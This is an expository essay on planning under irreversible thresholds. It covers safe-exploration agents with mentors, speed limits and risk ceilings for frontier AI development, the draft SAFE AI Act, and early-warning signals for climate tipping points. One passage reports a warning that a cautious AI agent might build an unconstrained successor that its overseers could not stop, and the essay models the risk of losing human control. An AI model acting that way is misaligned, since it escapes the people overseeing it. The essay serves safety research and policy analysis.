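Avoiding catastrophe is the agent's only goal in that model. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards in a world where its actions can permanently close off options. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Some definitions of success would rate an agent that goes to Hell as perfect, because every action there is equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and may have gone to Heaven. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help can both go to zero, even with infinitely many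 possible states and no chance to start again.

An agent whose rate of asking for advice goes to zero may still ask a great many questions. In Plaut and colleagues' bound, the rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. After a million steps this factor is about 3 per cent if n is 1, but 53 per cent if n is 10. The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 millimetres. An agent that compared spots by size alone would treat 3.1 millimetres as familiar after advice about 3, and the advice would be wrong. They rightly answer that a better description of the spots would place the two far apart, but finding that description requires knowing roughly where the jump is, and here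 the threshold's location is unknown.

### Pessimism about anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds caution into the agent's beliefs. The agent considers every computable world and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number (unrelated to the rate limit above). After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it could lose far more from a change than it could gain. Its past experience cannot rule out worlds in which everything goes on as before until a new kind of event occurs, after which the reward is −L forever.

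When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If L is 999, this happens as soon as the agent assigns a probability of 1 in 500 to permanent disaster, even if it expects perfect rewards otherwise. Mentors also take over at random for short periods so the agent can learn from them. The chance that such a period begins is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000.

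Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy will never be the first to cause an event that has a short enough description. Each additional bit in the description doubles the L needed for this protection. "The level has gone above 40" is a short description, so with a large enough L the agent would leave the first step beyond 40 to a mentor. With a still larger L, it would wait for several precedents.

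Such an agent would leave anything new to its mentors, whether harmless or disastrous, so nobody would make a harmless discovery that was beyond the mentors' ability. The agent as defined is also impossible to compute, so any real version would be an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

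### Who could be the mentor at the frontier?

The mentors in this literature are people such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon or a driver ready to take the wheel. They have experience with situations that are new to the agent. Nobody has comparable experience with a warmer Greenland or an AI system ten times larger than any yet built.

One reply is that a mentor doesn't need to know what lies ahead, because Ebtekar and Cohen require the mentor only to know a safe action, not to recognise every dangerous one. If a crossing would be detected at once, holding at the present level is safe, and a mentor could always recommend it. The guarantees would then apply, but they would ensure only that the agent does about as well as a mentor who never advances. In effect, the planner would have a fixed limit at the highest level reached so far. If catastrophes come with a delay, holding may not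 be safe, so even this mentor is unavailable.

A mentor who recommends advancing has no experience of the new level and must rely on other knowledge, such as physical theory, the geological record or trials on a smaller system. The agent is then about as safe as that knowledge is reliable. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using formal verification, mathematical proof about how a system behaves, to establish that a more adventurous mentor is safe. An existing AI model could serve as a mentor for a larger one, but it has no experience of the larger scale either.

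Plaut and colleagues hope that agents might one day learn without a mentor from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their model does not cover this. Such learning would work only where small harms come before large ones, and in that case the planner has a margin after all. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

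### Risk as a limit and risk as a price

Expected-value stopping allows a risky step if the gain is large enough, whereas safe exploration forbids any step with more than the permitted risk, however large the gain. Either rule can allow a step that the other forbids.

In the earlier case where there was probably no threshold, going to 100 was worth 144 on average and staying put was worth 80. A safe explorer with no margin to measure would stay at 0 and forgo the difference. But suppose a measurement certifies a step of 20 with a 1 per cent risk, and the step would add only 0.2 to a value of 80. A safe explorer may take it, and SafeMDP would, because it is designed to explore everything it safely can. An expected-value planner would refuse, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 80 is an expected loss of 0.8.

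The constraint also does not reflect how bad the catastrophe would be, unless the user adjusts δ. A δ of 1 per cent may be reasonable when recommending films but reckless when risking the collapse of an ice sheet. Whoever sets δ has to weigh the damage against the benefits, as an expected-value planner does at every step.

A planner can also treat a certificate as evidence and choose by expected value. In the running example with the uniform prior, the best plan was worth 81. Suppose a measurement now certifies 20 units with a 1 per cent risk, but the planner sees a 10 per cent chance that the assumed rate limit is wrong. If it is wrong, the planner falls back on the prior, which gives a 20 per cent risk for going to 20. The total risk is just under 3 per cent, and going to 20 is worth about 97. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the chance that the rate limit is wrong, which δ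 does not include.

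## Choosing how fast to advance and when to pause

Stopping levels and safety certificates limit how far a planner goes, but not how quickly. In the running example, an advance from 0 to 10 carries a 10 per cent risk whether it takes a day or a decade, because the risk comes from reaching levels not tried before. Waiting ten years before making the same advance only postpones the benefits. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the wait reduces the plan's expected gain over staying put from 1 to about 0.6.

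Going slowly can be more dangerous if there is also a state hazard. Suppose each unit of advance adds a step hazard of 1 per cent and each month at any level adds a state hazard of 0.1 per cent. Covering 10 units in 10 months carries a total risk of about 10 per cent, while covering them in 100 months carries about 18 per cent, because the slower pace adds 90 months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), sets out this accounting for AI.

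The accounting assumes that a unit of advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If hurried steps are more dangerous, perhaps because a laboratory skips tests, slowing down lowers the risk directly. Otherwise, slowing down helps only if the extra time brings some other benefit. The delayed effects of earlier steps may appear, which is how the legacy falls. Protection may also improve, or news may arrive while the planner can still act on it.

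Better protection can justify a long wait. Suppose research would halve the hazard rate in the running example. The planner would then stop at 40 instead of 10, which would raise the plan's value from 81 to 93. If holding at level 0 is safe, waiting is worthwhile even if the research takes 50 years. But total risk would rise from 10 to 23 per cent, because a planner who maximises expected value uses the protection to go further. Stopping at 10 with the same protection would cut the risk to about 5 per cent.

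### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of finding out whether a technology is dangerous. Learning by doing comes from increasing the technology's scale, and learning by waiting comes from time passing at a given scale. The two can depend on each other, since a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for some years.

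Suppose fully adopting a technology would bring a gain of 20 if it is harmless and a loss of 80 if it is harmful. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful, and nobody can undo the adoption. Adopting it at once has an expected value of −10. If a year-long study would settle the question, waiting is worth about 13.3, which is a 70 per cent chance of gaining 20, discounted for the year's delay.

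Now suppose that no study can settle the question, but a trial at a tenth of full scale would settle it immediately. The trial produces a gain of 2 if the technology is harmless and a loss of 8 if it is not. Starting the trial is worth 11.6, because the planner adopts the technology fully only after a good result. Waiting is worth nothing. If the planner could choose between the study and the trial, the study would be better only if it took less than about four years.

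This difference explains much of an apparent disagreement among economists. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) finds that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks as time passes. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2025) finds that learning can favour faster adoption if people discover the harms by using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo class the first paper's model as learning by waiting and the second's as learning by doing.

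The argument for faster adoption is strongest where small-scale use causes small harms that reveal the larger ones, and where people can withdraw the technology afterwards. Both conditions may fail when the threshold is catastrophic. In the running example, a safe advance shows only that the threshold is not within the levels already covered. Going faster provides that information sooner, but at the same risk.

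### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

So far, the planner has been a single decision maker who bears all the consequences. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears only part of the harm or collects an outsized share of the gains. The regulator can use taxes, fines or bans, and can base them on the firm's past scale and on what the regulator has learned.

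They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator first works out how it would scale the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own information. That path sets a cap on the firm's scale at each date. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may never exceed it. The cap rises faster or slower as the regulator learns from the technology's use or from the passage of time.

In the adoption example, suppose the study takes five years and a small trial would reveal nothing. Society should wait, which is worth about 10.9. A firm that bears only a twentieth of the harm would rather adopt at once, because doing so is worth 12.8 to the firm. The speed limit therefore allows no adoption for five years and full adoption after a favourable study.

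If the firm privately discovers that the technology is safe, it still has to wait five years. Society loses some benefits, but does no worse than if the regulator had been in direct control. If the study sometimes missed a harm, the firm's private knowledge could make society better off than the regulator planned. A firm that knew the technology was harmful would not adopt it even after a favourable study, because it would bear a twentieth of the harm and gain nothing.

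Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem generalises this. No policy gives society a better worst case than the speed limit, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the risk-loving preferences the model allows. The proof begins with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. No policy can do better than direct control against such a firm, so the outcome under direct control is an upper bound on what any policy can guarantee. The speed limit reaches that bound because a firm that is keener on risk than society will hold back only when doing so is also good for society.

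A regulator must also still want to keep its policy later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. A policy can be time-inconsistent because the firm acts strategically to influence future rules, or because the regulator has since learned that it isn't facing the kind of firm that justified a harsh measure. The regulator may also lose its reason to follow through once the technology has reached a larger scale.

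The second theorem, for a finite number of technology levels, shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that passes this test and also gives the best worst case. Other policies with the same worst case impose the same cap but add payments or charges below it. Some of these make it cheaper for the firm to go further, and a regulator would later want to remove them because the firm would then sometimes stop earlier, to society's benefit.

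To set the cap, the regulator needs the probability that the technology is bad, the gains and harms at each scale, and a model of how its own knowledge will grow. It must also be able to observe the firm's scale and enforce the cap. It doesn't need to know what the firm knows or how much risk the firm will accept. The "worst case" in the theorem therefore covers uncertainty about the firm but not about the technology. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, it will set the cap too high. The theorem doesn't protect against that mistake, so the regulator still faces the difficulty of finding a trustworthy prior.

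Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling. This outcome is weak evidence about whether a pause was reasonable at the time, since continuing could have been a bad gamble that happened to turn out well.

Their model can also include protective work, such as safety research, which may change the technology from bad to good over time, but no faster at larger scales. An adaptive speed limit is still the best robust policy. How low the limit should be depends on how much safety the extra time produces, which Gan models.

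### Promising both a limit on risk and a limit on delay

In the second half of 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to Pace the US Frontier*, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both propose slowing frontier AI. According to Gan's summary, Amodei argues that slowing capabilities growth could allow another year or two for aligning, understanding and testing AI systems, and that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

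The AI Futures Project lists four options, which Gan describes as follows:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, during which all computing power serves customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent
- a rule that companies may use only older models, for example nine months old, to do their AI research
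- a cap on the existential risk each company may cause, for example 1 per cent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

A leader that stopped advancing would stay ahead of its closest rival for about a year, by the project's estimate. A regulator might therefore want to promise both a *risk ceiling* (a maximum monthly hazard) and a *development deadline* (a maximum delay to every stage of progress). Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

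The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−K)

where K is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to K halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

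At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. The ceiling on the hazard is 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times to bring it down to that level.

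With all computing power devoted to safety and at the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus a year of delay. If research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. The promises can be compatible only if productivity is at least 57 per cent of the assumed value. The true minimum is higher, because this figure leaves no computing power for developing the model.

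Gan's practical policy is *learn then replay*. For the first 12 months the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, but a year late. Total computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have needed half of it now needs an eighth. The laboratory puts the other seven-eighths into safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed, a figure Gan calls the policy's productivity bound.

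| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Service value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Ceiling broken at the assumed productivity | 75% at the assumed productivity | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of the assumed value | 8% at that productivity, 2% at the assumed one | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% share for safety | 108% | 9% at the assumed productivity | 4.7% |
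| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 100% | 8% at the assumed productivity | 4.1% |

The 75 and 8 per cent figures assume different levels of productivity. At the lower level, the risk at full speed would exceed 75 per cent, so the policy's advantage is larger than it looks. The 13 per cent loss looks mild partly because it is averaged over five years, but customers get nothing for the first 30 months.

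The loss is much smaller in the last row than in the second because the regulator is surer that safety research works. It falls from 13 to 4.1 per cent when the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed value, instead of only below 69 per cent of it. Evidence about how much safety research lowers the hazard would therefore be valuable even if the hazard stayed the same.

The total risk can be high even if the monthly hazard stays under the ceiling. A hazard of 4.9 per cent a month for 30 months gives a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. Learn then replay does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator who cares about the total risk could instead cap the cumulative hazard. For example, a cap of 0.105 would keep the total risk to 10 per cent.

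### How far to trust the scenario

Gan takes the main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of allowable delay, from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The project also judges that requiring companies to show their systems are safe would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. Gan says the results follow from the example's judgments and are not estimates.

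Gan treats this last judgment as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates from it how productive safety research must be. By this calculation, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The model can't show that safety research works, because the calculation starts from a judgment that it does.

Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, from a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent and from surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan reports that a lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity bounds, but this is because the ceiling falls in proportion. A regulator who kept the same ceiling but believed the danger was smaller would need less safety knowledge to meet it.

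The laboratory in this model also learns nothing from surviving, because its hazards are known functions of the level and only the productivity of research is uncertain. The planner in the running example can pause safely at any level already reached, whereas Gan's laboratory runs a risk every month it waits.

### When an early pause is better than a late one

A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues as long as the current model is in use. Gan derives a simple condition for whether another month of pause lowers the total risk, assuming that the laboratory then resumes the same path at the same pace. It does if

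m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. The value of a pause falls as the laboratory advances, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. By about month 16 the value is negative. If a planner waits until the danger is obvious, pausing may increase the hazard unless it also takes the dangerous model out of use.

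If research computing power is moved to safety, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later start does better. Waiting can have advantages, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and knowledge gained from early models may lose its value when applied to later ones. A later pause is better if the extra protection it gives the remaining stages outweighs the protection lost in earlier stages plus any extra risk from pausing at a more dangerous level.

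Gan tests both reasons for waiting. In these tests the chance of catastrophe without a pause is always 75 per cent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
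| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both reasons apply, and even then the gain is about three percentage points. Losing half of the early knowledge does far more damage than choosing the wrong month. These results assume that the danger ends with the period. If it continued, knowledge gained late would reduce the risk in later years, and late pauses would be worth more.

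A monthly risk ceiling narrows the choice of when to pause, since a later pause can't undo an earlier breach. With the technology in the table's last row and a ceiling of 15 per cent a month, a 12-month pause meets both the ceiling and the deadline only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. The knowledge from an earlier pause is too weak by the time the final models arrive, and by month 15.8 the laboratory reaches the ceiling. Within that window, starting at month 13.5 gives the lowest total risk, although starting at month 9.2 would have given a lower one if the ceiling had allowed it. Under the scenario's own ceiling of 4.9 per cent, no starting month works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months and the deadline allows 12.

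### Limits on computing power

A risk ceiling fixes the hazard, but the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Rules on the use of computing power set the dates in advance, so the delay is predictable and the risk depends on how well safety research works.

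Rules that slow capability research could do harm if safety research produced nothing. In that case, cutting capability research's share of computing power from 50 to 7.7 per cent would stretch the period from 18 to 30 months and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds time late in the period, when each month is most dangerous.

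A 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points in the same circumstances, even though nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. This benefit disappears if rapid steps are riskier per unit than slow ones. The AI Futures Project also worries that computing power left idle under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ended.

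Regulators can observe some of these quantities more easily than others. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power and can distinguish training a model from running it. It is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, so a company could appear to meet a required safety share by labeling capability research as safety research. A ceiling avoids that problem but requires measuring the hazard.

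### The draft SAFE AI Act

A US bill would let a government body set speed limits of this kind. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, on 19 November 2026. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes required safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but it doesn't mention limits on the growth of capabilities.

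The draft text that followed does contain such limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these powers as in effect allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

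On 4 December 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft, with Maloy as its only Republican backer. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the full-speed period in Gan's scenario. If the bill became law on the day that period began, companies going at full speed would reach the end of the period just as the limits took effect.

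A limit on capability growth would work like the computing rules in Gan's model, setting the pace of advance but not the level of risk. Its effect on safety would depend on what companies did with the extra time and on whether CAISI changed the limit as evidence came in. Unlike a growth limit, the emergency orders could end the state hazard from running a dangerous model by taking it out of use, as long as no copies remained elsewhere.

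## What an alarm, or its absence, should change

A pause prevents a catastrophe only if someone orders it before the system reaches the threshold. Some systems give an *early-warning signal*, a measurement that changes as the threshold gets closer. This signal is weaker evidence than the margin in safe exploration, which would let a planner calculate how far the next step could safely go. The signal only changes how likely the planner should think it is that the threshold is near, and it is sometimes wrong.

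### Why some systems slow down near a threshold

A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small knock. If the bowl becomes shallower, the marble takes longer to return and each knock carries it further. Eventually one side of the bowl flattens out and the marble rolls away. Researchers call the slower return *critical slowing down*.

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, give the standard mathematics. Near its resting state, the system's deviation y follows

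dy = −α × y × dt + σ × dW

where α is the rate of return, σ is the strength of the random knocks and dW is the knock in a short time dt. Two statistics rise as α falls towards zero. Autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next, equals e^(−αΔ) for readings a time Δ apart, so it climbs towards 1. The variance equals σ²/(2α), so it grows without limit. If α falls from 1 to 0.1 a year, the autocorrelation of yearly readings rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance increases tenfold.

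Extending the trend in α gives a different date for reaching zero depending on the type of threshold. If the pressure on the system grows steadily, the square of α falls in a straight line as the system approaches a fold, where the resting state disappears. Before a Hopf threshold, where the resting state gives way to growing swings, α itself falls in a straight line. Suppose α has dropped from 1 to 0.8 over 20 years. A fold would then be about 36 years away and a Hopf threshold 80 years away, and the data so far might fit either.

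### Thresholds that give no such sign

The method assumes that the system is drifting slowly towards a point where its resting state loses stability. It also needs small random disturbances, plenty of good data and steady pressure in one direction. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how to check these assumptions for a real system.

A large enough shock can push a system past a threshold even if the system has lost no resilience. Du Plessis and colleagues give the example of a glacial lake that drains after extreme rainfall. In such cases, we may only be able to estimate the chance of the event in a given period.

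Rapid change can also tip a system that would have survived the same change if it had come slowly. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) reports that the Atlantic's large-scale circulation may have no fixed breaking temperature, because the pace of warming could decide whether it collapses. A single threshold level S would not fully describe such a system, so a planner would need a speed limit as well as a stopping level.

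In ecology, the reliability of warning signals varies with the mechanism behind the collapse. According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, shallow lakes provide the strongest evidence for slowing down before a collapse, while the usual signals are weak and inconsistent in coral reefs.

Slowing down can also precede harmless transitions, and it doesn't show which state the system would move to, as Lohmann (2026) notes in *Predicting tipping points*. Some simulations of Greenland's ice sheet, for example, have stable states in which only the north or only the south has collapsed. So even after a correct alarm, the planner may not know the damage, D.

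### Acting on a test that is sometimes wrong

The planner in the running example has reached level 10 safely and would normally stop there. Suppose a test now checks whether the threshold lies within the next 20 units, with miss and false-alarm rates of 20 per cent each. The threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the 90 units between 10 and 100, so the results divide as follows.

| Result | Threshold within the next 20 units | Threshold further away | Total |
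|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Silence | 4 | 56 | 60 |

Before the test, the chance that the threshold lay within the next 20 units was 20 in 90, or 22 per cent. If the test raises no alarm, that chance falls to 4 in 60, or 6.7 per cent. The planner should then go to 30, which is worth 102.7 on average, but no further. The test covers nothing beyond 30, and another unit would bring an expected loss of about 1.6 for a gain of 1.

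After an alarm, the chance that the threshold is within range is 53 per cent, so the planner should stay at 10. Staying would be justified even if the threshold were within range after only one alarm in four.

Altogether, the test raises the expected value from 90 to 98.4. It also raises the risk of catastrophe by 4.4 percentage points, because without the test the planner would have stayed at 10 and run no further risk.

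These figures depend heavily on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is 80 per cent, the test stays silent for 80 per cent of near thresholds and 80 per cent of distant ones, so silence carries no information. Going to 30 is then worth 85.6, less than the 90 for staying. A planner who believes the miss rate is 20 per cent will still go to 30 after silence. That policy has an average value of 86.4 and a catastrophe risk of nearly 18 per cent, so the planner would be better off without the test.

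The planner does not need to know the miss rate exactly. If no alarm sounds, 30 remains the best stopping point until the miss rate reaches about 51 per cent. Above that, the planner should take a shorter step, and at 80 per cent none at all. But miss rates are hard to estimate precisely. If the test missed two of ten systems that were near their thresholds, the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 56 per cent.

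### Where to set the trigger

Most tests produce a number, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as an alarm. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) includes this choice in a management model. A manager decides, for example, how many fish to catch from a stock with an unknown tipping point. A scientific agency monitors the stock's response and calculates an indicator that rises as the tipping point approaches. If the indicator passes a trigger value, the agency sends an alarm. The manager updates the odds and chooses the next catch.

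A lower trigger means fewer misses and more false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the planner at level 10, assuming that readings follow a bell curve with the same spread whether the threshold is near or distant, and that one possible trigger gives the 20 per cent error rates used above.

| Trigger | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Expected value | Added catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
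| Very low | 1% | 74% | 93.8 | 0.2% |
| Low | 5% | 48% | 97.0 | 1.1% |
| Highest expected value | 16% | 24% | 98.5 | 3.6% |
| Equal error rates | 20% | 20% | 98.4 | 4.4% |
| High | 48% | 5% | 95.1 | 10.8% |

Statisticians often choose the trigger that comes closest to zero misses and zero false alarms, which here is the one with equal error rates. This treats the two errors as equally bad. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning system's skill depends on what is gained and lost by acting on it. In the example, the planner loses 90 units from a miss and only 20, the forgone advance, from a false alarm. The larger loss from a miss favors a lower trigger, but distant thresholds are three and a half times as likely as near ones, so the best trigger is only slightly lower than the one with equal error rates.

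A trigger above the third row makes no sense for this planner, because it would bring more risk and less value. Below that row, the planner gives up value to reduce risk. Diekert and colleagues find the same pattern in their model. According to the University of Augsburg's summary, *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions*, the trigger should always lie between the level that adds the most economic value and the level that reduces risk the most, with its exact position depending on the manager's preferences.

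The size of the damage matters too, as Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Early warning systems*. If the catastrophe in the running example left −90 instead of 0, the trigger with the highest expected value would miss only 8 per cent of near thresholds and raise a false alarm for 39 per cent of distant ones.

The best trigger may also move over time, although people usually have to fix one in advance. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) compares indicators in a model that divides the ocean into boxes and rapidly changes the pressure on them. If the best trigger for each moment is known, the salinity of the northern box performs as well as a more elaborate indicator, the system's distance from a moving boundary between recovery and collapse. With a fixed trigger, the distance performs better because its natural trigger, zero, stays close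 to the best one. But calculating the boundary requires knowing the future pressure on the system.

### Why silence can raise the total risk

Diekert and colleagues find that a warning system makes it optimal to take more cautious steps early on and, if no alarm comes, riskier steps later. The total risk of tipping can end up higher than it would be without a warning system, even when managers make the best use of the information.

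The caution arises because their indicator works only when the system is already under some stress, so the manager has to take a risk to get a reading and has reason to keep that risk small. Suppose the planner in the running example starts at 0 and the test works from level 5 upwards. The planner would go straight to 10 if there were no test, but should now stop at 5 and test there. That plan is worth 89.4, compared with 88.6 for going to 10 before testing.

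If the test at 5 raises no alarm, the planner goes on to 25. The total catastrophe risk of this plan is 9 per cent, slightly below the 10 per cent risk without a test. The planner could then repeat the test at 25, with errors independent of those in the first test, and go on to 45 if there is again no alarm. Adding this step raises the plan's total risk to 12.2 per cent and its expected value to about 93.

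The extra risk comes from going past the original stopping level of 10 after silence. The planner could instead use the test only to decide whether to stop early, testing at 5, staying there after an alarm and going no further than 10 after silence. This plan is worth 83.1 and carries a 6 per cent risk, so it has a higher value and a lower risk than the plan without a test. It gives up most of the test's economic value but does far less harm if the miss rate is higher than stated.

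### How often real signals fail

In *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. One reason is that the indicators need a lot of data. With 50 yearly readings and a true autocorrelation of 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 would be hard to tell from chance.

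Long records help, but collecting them may take longer than anyone can wait. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports that in a climate model, the signals gave up to 250 years' warning after about 550 years of monitoring. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) puts the instrumental record of the real circulation at about 20 years.

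In a second paper, *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings criticised testing indicators on systems already known to have collapsed. A system that collapses by chance has often drifted towards the threshold beforehand. This drift can look like slowing down, and someone who studies only collapses will mistake it for a warning. As Du Plessis and colleagues explain, such a study measures how often a warning comes before a collapse, but not how often the same warning appears and no collapse follows.

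This matters most when collapses are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are near a threshold and the test has the same 20 per cent error rates as before. It raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct. A study of only those 50 systems would report that the test caught 80 per cent of them.

The largest climate thresholds have no comparable past cases on which to test a prediction method, so Lohmann calls predicting them a "zero-shot" problem. Researchers have to use climate models instead, and an error rate measured in a model holds for the real system only if the model is right about how that system tips.

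### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea-surface temperatures as a stand-in for the circulation's strength and looked for rising variance and autocorrelation in them. They fitted a model of an approaching fold, extended the trend, and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range from 2025 to 2095.

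Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times* (2024) that extending the trend relies on doubtful assumptions, that a single temperature record may not represent the circulation, and that changes in how people collected the data and filled gaps can alter the result. Du Plessis and colleagues similarly argue that smoothing and gap-filling can change both variance and autocorrelation, the two quantities that are supposed to reveal the slowing down. The range from 2025 to 2095 is too narrow because it assumes the fitted model is correct.

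*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes a signal based on physics rather than statistics. In a detailed climate model, adding fresh water made the Atlantic circulation collapse. Before the collapse, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carried across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum. Reconstructions of the present ocean suggested that the real circulation was on the way to tipping. The usual statistical signals were less dependable in the same simulation because they changed with the period analysed. But a single simulated collapse can't show how often the new signal would raise a false alarm.

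In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the circulation. MacGilchrist and colleagues report broad agreement that it will weaken as the planet warms, and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. False alarms were a major concern. The experts disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened and whether realistic warming could make it tip.

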